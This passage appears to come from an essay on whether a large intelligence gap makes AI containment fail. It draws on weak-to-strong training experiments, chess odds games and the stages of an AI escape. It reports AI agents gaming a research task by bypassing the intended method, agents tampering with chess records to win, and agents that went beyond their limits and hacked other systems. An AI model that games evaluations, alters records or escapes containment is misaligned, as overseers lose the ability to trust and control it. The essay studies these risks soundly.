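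Fixed schedules matter because a timer that cuts an AI's power every evening doesn't rely on a keeper to notice that something is wrong. But Hinton's objections to off switches apply to timers too, so even this advantage depends partly on people.

Builders can combine several safeguards, but a wide gap in intelligence makes the combination weaker than it appears. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, independently of the others, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But if all three rely on people understanding the AI better than it understands them, an AI that defeats one will probably defeat the others for the same reason, and the chance that all three fail could be close to one in ten. A fourth safeguard of that kind would help very little. A limit on the AI's power supply would help more, since outthinking people isn't enough to defeat it.

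## Experiments with measured gaps in ability

With AI models and chess programs, researchers can choose the size of the gap in ability between two parties, change it while keeping other things the same, and count failures as well as successes. Nobody has measured the gap between humans and gorillas or between an adult and a five-year-old, and nobody can widen or narrow those gaps to see what happens.

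None of these experiments includes a superintelligent AI, so their results still have to generalize to one. Biologists sometimes solve the same problem when they use tests on rats to predict how chemicals will affect people.

### The extrapolator's circle

Aflatoxins, poisons produced by certain moulds, cause cancer in rats, but experimenters found no such effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins get cancer more often, but something else might explain that, and feeding people the poison to find out would be unethical. Anyone who wants to learn about humans from rats has to know that humans react as rats do and not as mice do, but someone who already knew that wouldn't need the rats.

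The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the *extrapolator's circle*. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, explains why Steel rejects the easiest way out, which is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a known reason why it wouldn't. On that rule, extrapolation would be easiest to justify in the cases people knew least about. (Bartha's test for analogies includes a similar condition, but his test only decides what deserves investigation.)

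Steel's own solution is *comparative process tracing*, which *Models and mechanisms* proposes as a way to justify extrapolation when the two cases differ in some of their causes and researchers know little about the target. Researchers break the causal process into stages and compare the two cases at the stages where an important difference is most likely. If any earlier difference would show up at a later stage, they can check the later one alone.

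For aflatoxins, the comparison went like this:

1. In the first phase of metabolism, all three species process the poison in similar ways, though mice do it faster.
2. In the second phase, mice make it harmless very efficiently, while rats and humans don't.
3. In rat liver cells, what is left binds to DNA and causes a particular mutation. Researchers found the same mutation in human cells in the laboratory.

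They concluded that the rat was a better model than the mouse without giving the poison to people. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* similarly argues that an extrapolation is more reliable the more directly it establishes that the two cases share a mechanism. *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022) describes Steel's method as similar in spirit to older accounts of analogy but more detailed, and suggests that people can sometimes extrapolate without it.

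An escape from containment can also be broken into four stages: the AI has a reason to get past its limits, it finds a way, its keepers fail to stop it in time, and they then fail to regain control. Gorillas never set limits for humans, so their history has no equivalent to any of these stages, but an AI agent in a test environment can go through all four.

Test results from current models apply to a superintelligent AI better for some stages of an escape than for others. A superintelligent AI would be at least as good at finding flaws as any current model, so if a current model can find a way out, the superintelligent one could too. Trott makes a similar point about aflatoxins, which cause less DNA damage in rats than in humans, so the effect in rats may be a lower limit for the effect in humans. There is no such limit for motives, since a more able AI might have better or worse aims than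 today's models. But containment has to hold whatever the AI wants, so testers can skip that stage by telling a model to try to escape.

Steel also warns that applying a result can change the conditions it depended on. His example is an irrigation project that let Malaysian villagers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. Everyone gained at first. But landowners now had to harvest quickly, so they rented machines and stopped hiring their poorer neighbours. Similarly, an off switch that worked in a trial might go unused once people depended on the AI for electricity.

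### Weak models as teachers

The best-known experiments with a chosen gap come from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people could train an AI whose work they couldn't judge. They used a weak model in place of the people and a strong model in place of the superhuman AI:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task, then had it answer new questions. It got some of them wrong.
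2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on the small model's answers, including the wrong ones.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with a perfect teacher. They called this the ceiling.

Their measure of success was the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60 per cent of questions right, the ceiling is 80 per cent and the student gets 70 per cent, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A student that only copied its teacher would score 0.

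Students almost always did better than their teachers, even though their training rewarded them for giving the same answers, including the wrong ones. This held across a range of models in which the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in initial training as the smallest. How much better the students did depended on the task.

| Task | PGR with plain training | Effect of a stronger student | What helped |
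|---|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rose | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 across the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, above 0.4 for some small gaps | PGR fell | Training a chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one |
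| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | Usually about 0.1 | PGR stayed low | First training the student on the text of the answers, without the ratings |

A wider gap in ability came with better results on language questions but worse results on chess puzzles, so the size of the gap doesn't by itself determine how well a weak teacher can do. The poor results on the third task, predicting what people prefer, matter most for alignment because companies use models of those preferences to teach their chatbots good behaviour.

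The student's shortfall can also grow while the PGR stays the same. If the teacher scores 60 per cent and the PGR is 0.5, the student falls 5 points short of a ceiling of 70 per cent, but 15 points short of a ceiling of 90 per cent.

Burns and colleagues think weak teaching works because the strong model has already learned much of what it needs, and the teacher only has to indicate which parts to use. They list two ways their experiments may be easier than the real problem. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may learn to repeat human mistakes. The students had no comparable practice at predicting small models. Second, the students' training text probably included examples of people doing similar tasks, but a superhuman model may have no examples of superhuman work to learn from. An experiment with images was mildly reassuring on the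 second point, because the student did much better than its teacher even though it had not been trained on labelled pictures before.

For containment, a more important difference is that the students had no reason to resist. The experiments tested how well a weak teacher could convey the right aims, which is a question of alignment. Even a perfect PGR wouldn't show that the teacher could have confined the student.

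### Later results on weak teachers

Later work supports the idea that weak teaching draws out existing knowledge. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen models, which had a strong background in mathematics and science, learned well from weak supervision in those subjects. They failed on graph problems, where they lacked that background, and Llama models failed in all three areas. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how weak training can bring out what a strong model already knows. A superintelligent AI would very likely know what people mean by good conduct, but that does not mean it would care about it.

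The teacher can also contribute knowledge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student that gets 60 per cent of answers right can reach 75 per cent by learning from a teacher that gets only 70. Its explanation is that each knows things the other doesn't. People would have less to contribute if the AI already knew everything they know, though they might still know better what they want.

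Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that when the data changed, plain training by weak teachers often left the strong model worse than those teachers. They got better results with several teachers and a method that learned which ones to rely on. *Trust Functions* (2026) presents a method that learns which of a single teacher's answers to trust, and describes the results as "near-lossless". *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves that in some mathematical models the student beats its teacher only if it learns from neither too few nor too many of the teacher's answers.

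Other researchers have given the weaker party an easier job than teaching. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticises a strong model's answer and the strong model revises it. The answers improve even though the critic may be unable to solve the problem. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) reports that people without expert knowledge can steer AI to expert-level results if another AI helps them work out what they want. Both results are evidence that a supervisor can be useful without being able to do the job, although the comparisons with children encourage the opposite assumption. But the models in these studies were willing to take advice, unlike Cotra's Schemers.

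In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Anthropic, April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe how two people spent seven days tuning existing methods on a pair of small models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the copies' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. But when Anthropic's researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

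Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the method badly, and they tried only one method. Even so, this is the extrapolator's circle on a small scale. Although the small models and Sonnet 4 were all language models, nobody could tell that the result wouldn't carry over to Sonnet 4 until they tried it, which isn't possible in advance with a superintelligent AI.

The Claude agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignore the teacher. Another, which was supposed to have a model judge pieces of code, found it could run them to see whether they worked. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. The cheating may be better evidence about supervising capable AI than the scores, because the agents, unlike the students, were looking for ways around the rules.

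Researchers have also begun to measure how the success of oversight changes with the ability of the models involved, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes.

### Chess with missing pieces

Chess players compete with each other, unlike the two parties in the weak-to-strong experiments. A stronger player can make a game more even by starting without some pieces, which is called giving odds. The results of these games show roughly how much of an advantage in starting resources makes up for a given gap in ability.

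titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, describes playing the engine Stockfish 14 this way. titotal is an amateur with an estimated rating of 1,100, and Stockfish's was about 3,550. With equal pieces, the ratings gave titotal about one chance in 1.3 million of winning a game. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games, and when it was missing only a rook, titotal needed about 50 games to get one win.

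Commenters on *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* objected that Stockfish was badly suited to the test. It assumes that its opponent will find the best reply, so it doesn't set the simple traps that an amateur would fall into. According to *Search-contempt* (2025), before 2023 even the best engines couldn't consistently beat players rated above 2,000 when giving odds. The developers of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, then trained versions specially for such games.

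Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) compares two matches from 2024 in which Leela started without a knight. In March, the grandmaster David Navara beat a version with an ordinary network, winning six games, losing two and drawing two. In December, Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating as Navara, played a version trained for handicap games. He won one game, lost six and drew seven. The handicap and the human level were about the same in both matches, but the December version had learned to exploit human mistakes. *Search-contempt* reports that letting earlier versions calculate further made them better at handicap games only up to a point, after which they played more like ordinary engines and did worse.

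Several later contests used the specially trained versions. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, and Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, report scores against individual grandmasters. Two Leela Chess Zero articles cover other formats. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers slow games against a group of club and master-level players, and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a public challenge with a $300 prize.

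| What Leela gave up | Speed | Human side | Result for the humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Slow | Joel Benjamin | Led 4–3 with one game left |
| Knight | Fast | Hikaru Nakamura | Lost 2–14 |
| Rook | Fast | Hikaru Nakamura | Lost 4.5–9.5 |
| Rook | Slow | 17 players in Jerusalem | 5 wins, 8 draws, 18 losses |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Fast | Jeffery Xiong | Won 20–14 |

Several other grandmasters tried the challenge, but only Xiong won it. In Jerusalem, the human players had an average rating of 2,166, and none won a game with an accuracy score below 97 per cent. So even with an extra rook, they had to avoid almost every mistake to win.

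Time to think made more difference than whether the engine gave up a rook or a knight. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games its engine would break even with a player rated about 2,400 when it gives up a rook and about 2,600 when it gives up a knight, a difference of about 200 points. With a rook missing, the engine performed about 600 points better in fast games than in slow ones. If something similar holds for containment, being able to slow an AI down could help its keepers more than a moderate increase in their other resources.

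An advantage is also worth less to someone who can't use it well. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player near international-master level, but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Cotra's heir, who has a trillion dollars but doesn't know whom to hire, is in much the same position as the eight-year-old.

### Why a closed game may mislead

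The chess results show that no gap in ability is large enough to guarantee a win from every starting position. A player with only a king left can't checkmate anyone, even with perfect play. But chess may overstate or understate how much advantage people would need over an AI.

Chess players take turns, so an engine that thinks a thousand times faster than its opponent still has to wait for each move, but an AI outside a game wouldn't have to. Chess players can also see the whole board and know the game has started. One commenter on titotal's experiment argues that a clever party with few resources would hide, make allies and gather strength before any open fight. titotal accepts that secrecy, new technology and betrayal favour the more intelligent side.

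On the other hand, people might start with an advantage much greater than a queen. They could control all of an AI's electricity, and if they discovered a dangerous system early enough, they could destroy the computers it ran on. Chance also matters more outside chess. Another commenter points out that a much cleverer forecaster may predict the weather on a particular day next year hardly any better than an ordinary one. In a single contest that depends on such unpredictable events, greater intelligence might not help much.

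Greater skill at chess doesn't protect a player whose opponent can alter the board. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) mentions a report in which AI agents playing against the chess engine Stockfish occasionally changed the position of the pieces in the computer's records. They did this more often when told that they couldn't win by normal play.

### Failures without a large gap

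According to Egan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in July and August 2026 that AI agents had gone beyond their limits and hacked into other systems. These agents were not superior to people overall, so containment can fail without a large ability gap. The gap hypothesis claims that a large gap is sufficient for containment to fail, and these incidents don't show whether that is true.

The incidents can still change a forecast. In the worked example with the apes, the forecaster began at 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.55. The incidents mainly affect the 0.4, her probability of containment failure if the gap hypothesis is false. If she raises it to 0.6 because of them, her forecast rises to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.69, even though she is no more confident of the gap hypothesis than before. She could reasonably raise the 0.4 by less if she thought the companies had made careless mistakes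 and would fix them.

Studies of AI itself can also be weak evidence. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, compared studies of scheming by AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, which impressed many people. But researchers collected such anecdotes without checking how often apes produced apt combinations by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues found similar faults in work on scheming, including a reliance on anecdotes and a lack of control conditions.

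Their criticism is strongest against claims about *why* an AI did something. If an agent broke into another company's computers, it was able to, whatever its reasons. But a list of break-ins doesn't give a failure rate unless we also know how many agents were running and how well their developers had confined them.

To test whether a large gap is sufficient, researchers could build one good barrier and tell a series of increasingly capable models to get past it. If the weaker models failed and the stronger ones succeeded, the result would support the gap hypothesis, at least for that barrier. If the barrier held equally well against all of them, that would be a reason to doubt the hypothesis over the range of abilities tested. The experiment could go only as far as the most capable model available, so anyone applying its results to a superintelligent AI would still face the extrapolator's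 circle. But they would be extrapolating much less than they would from gorillas, because they would be extending a measured trend among AI systems that had tried to escape.
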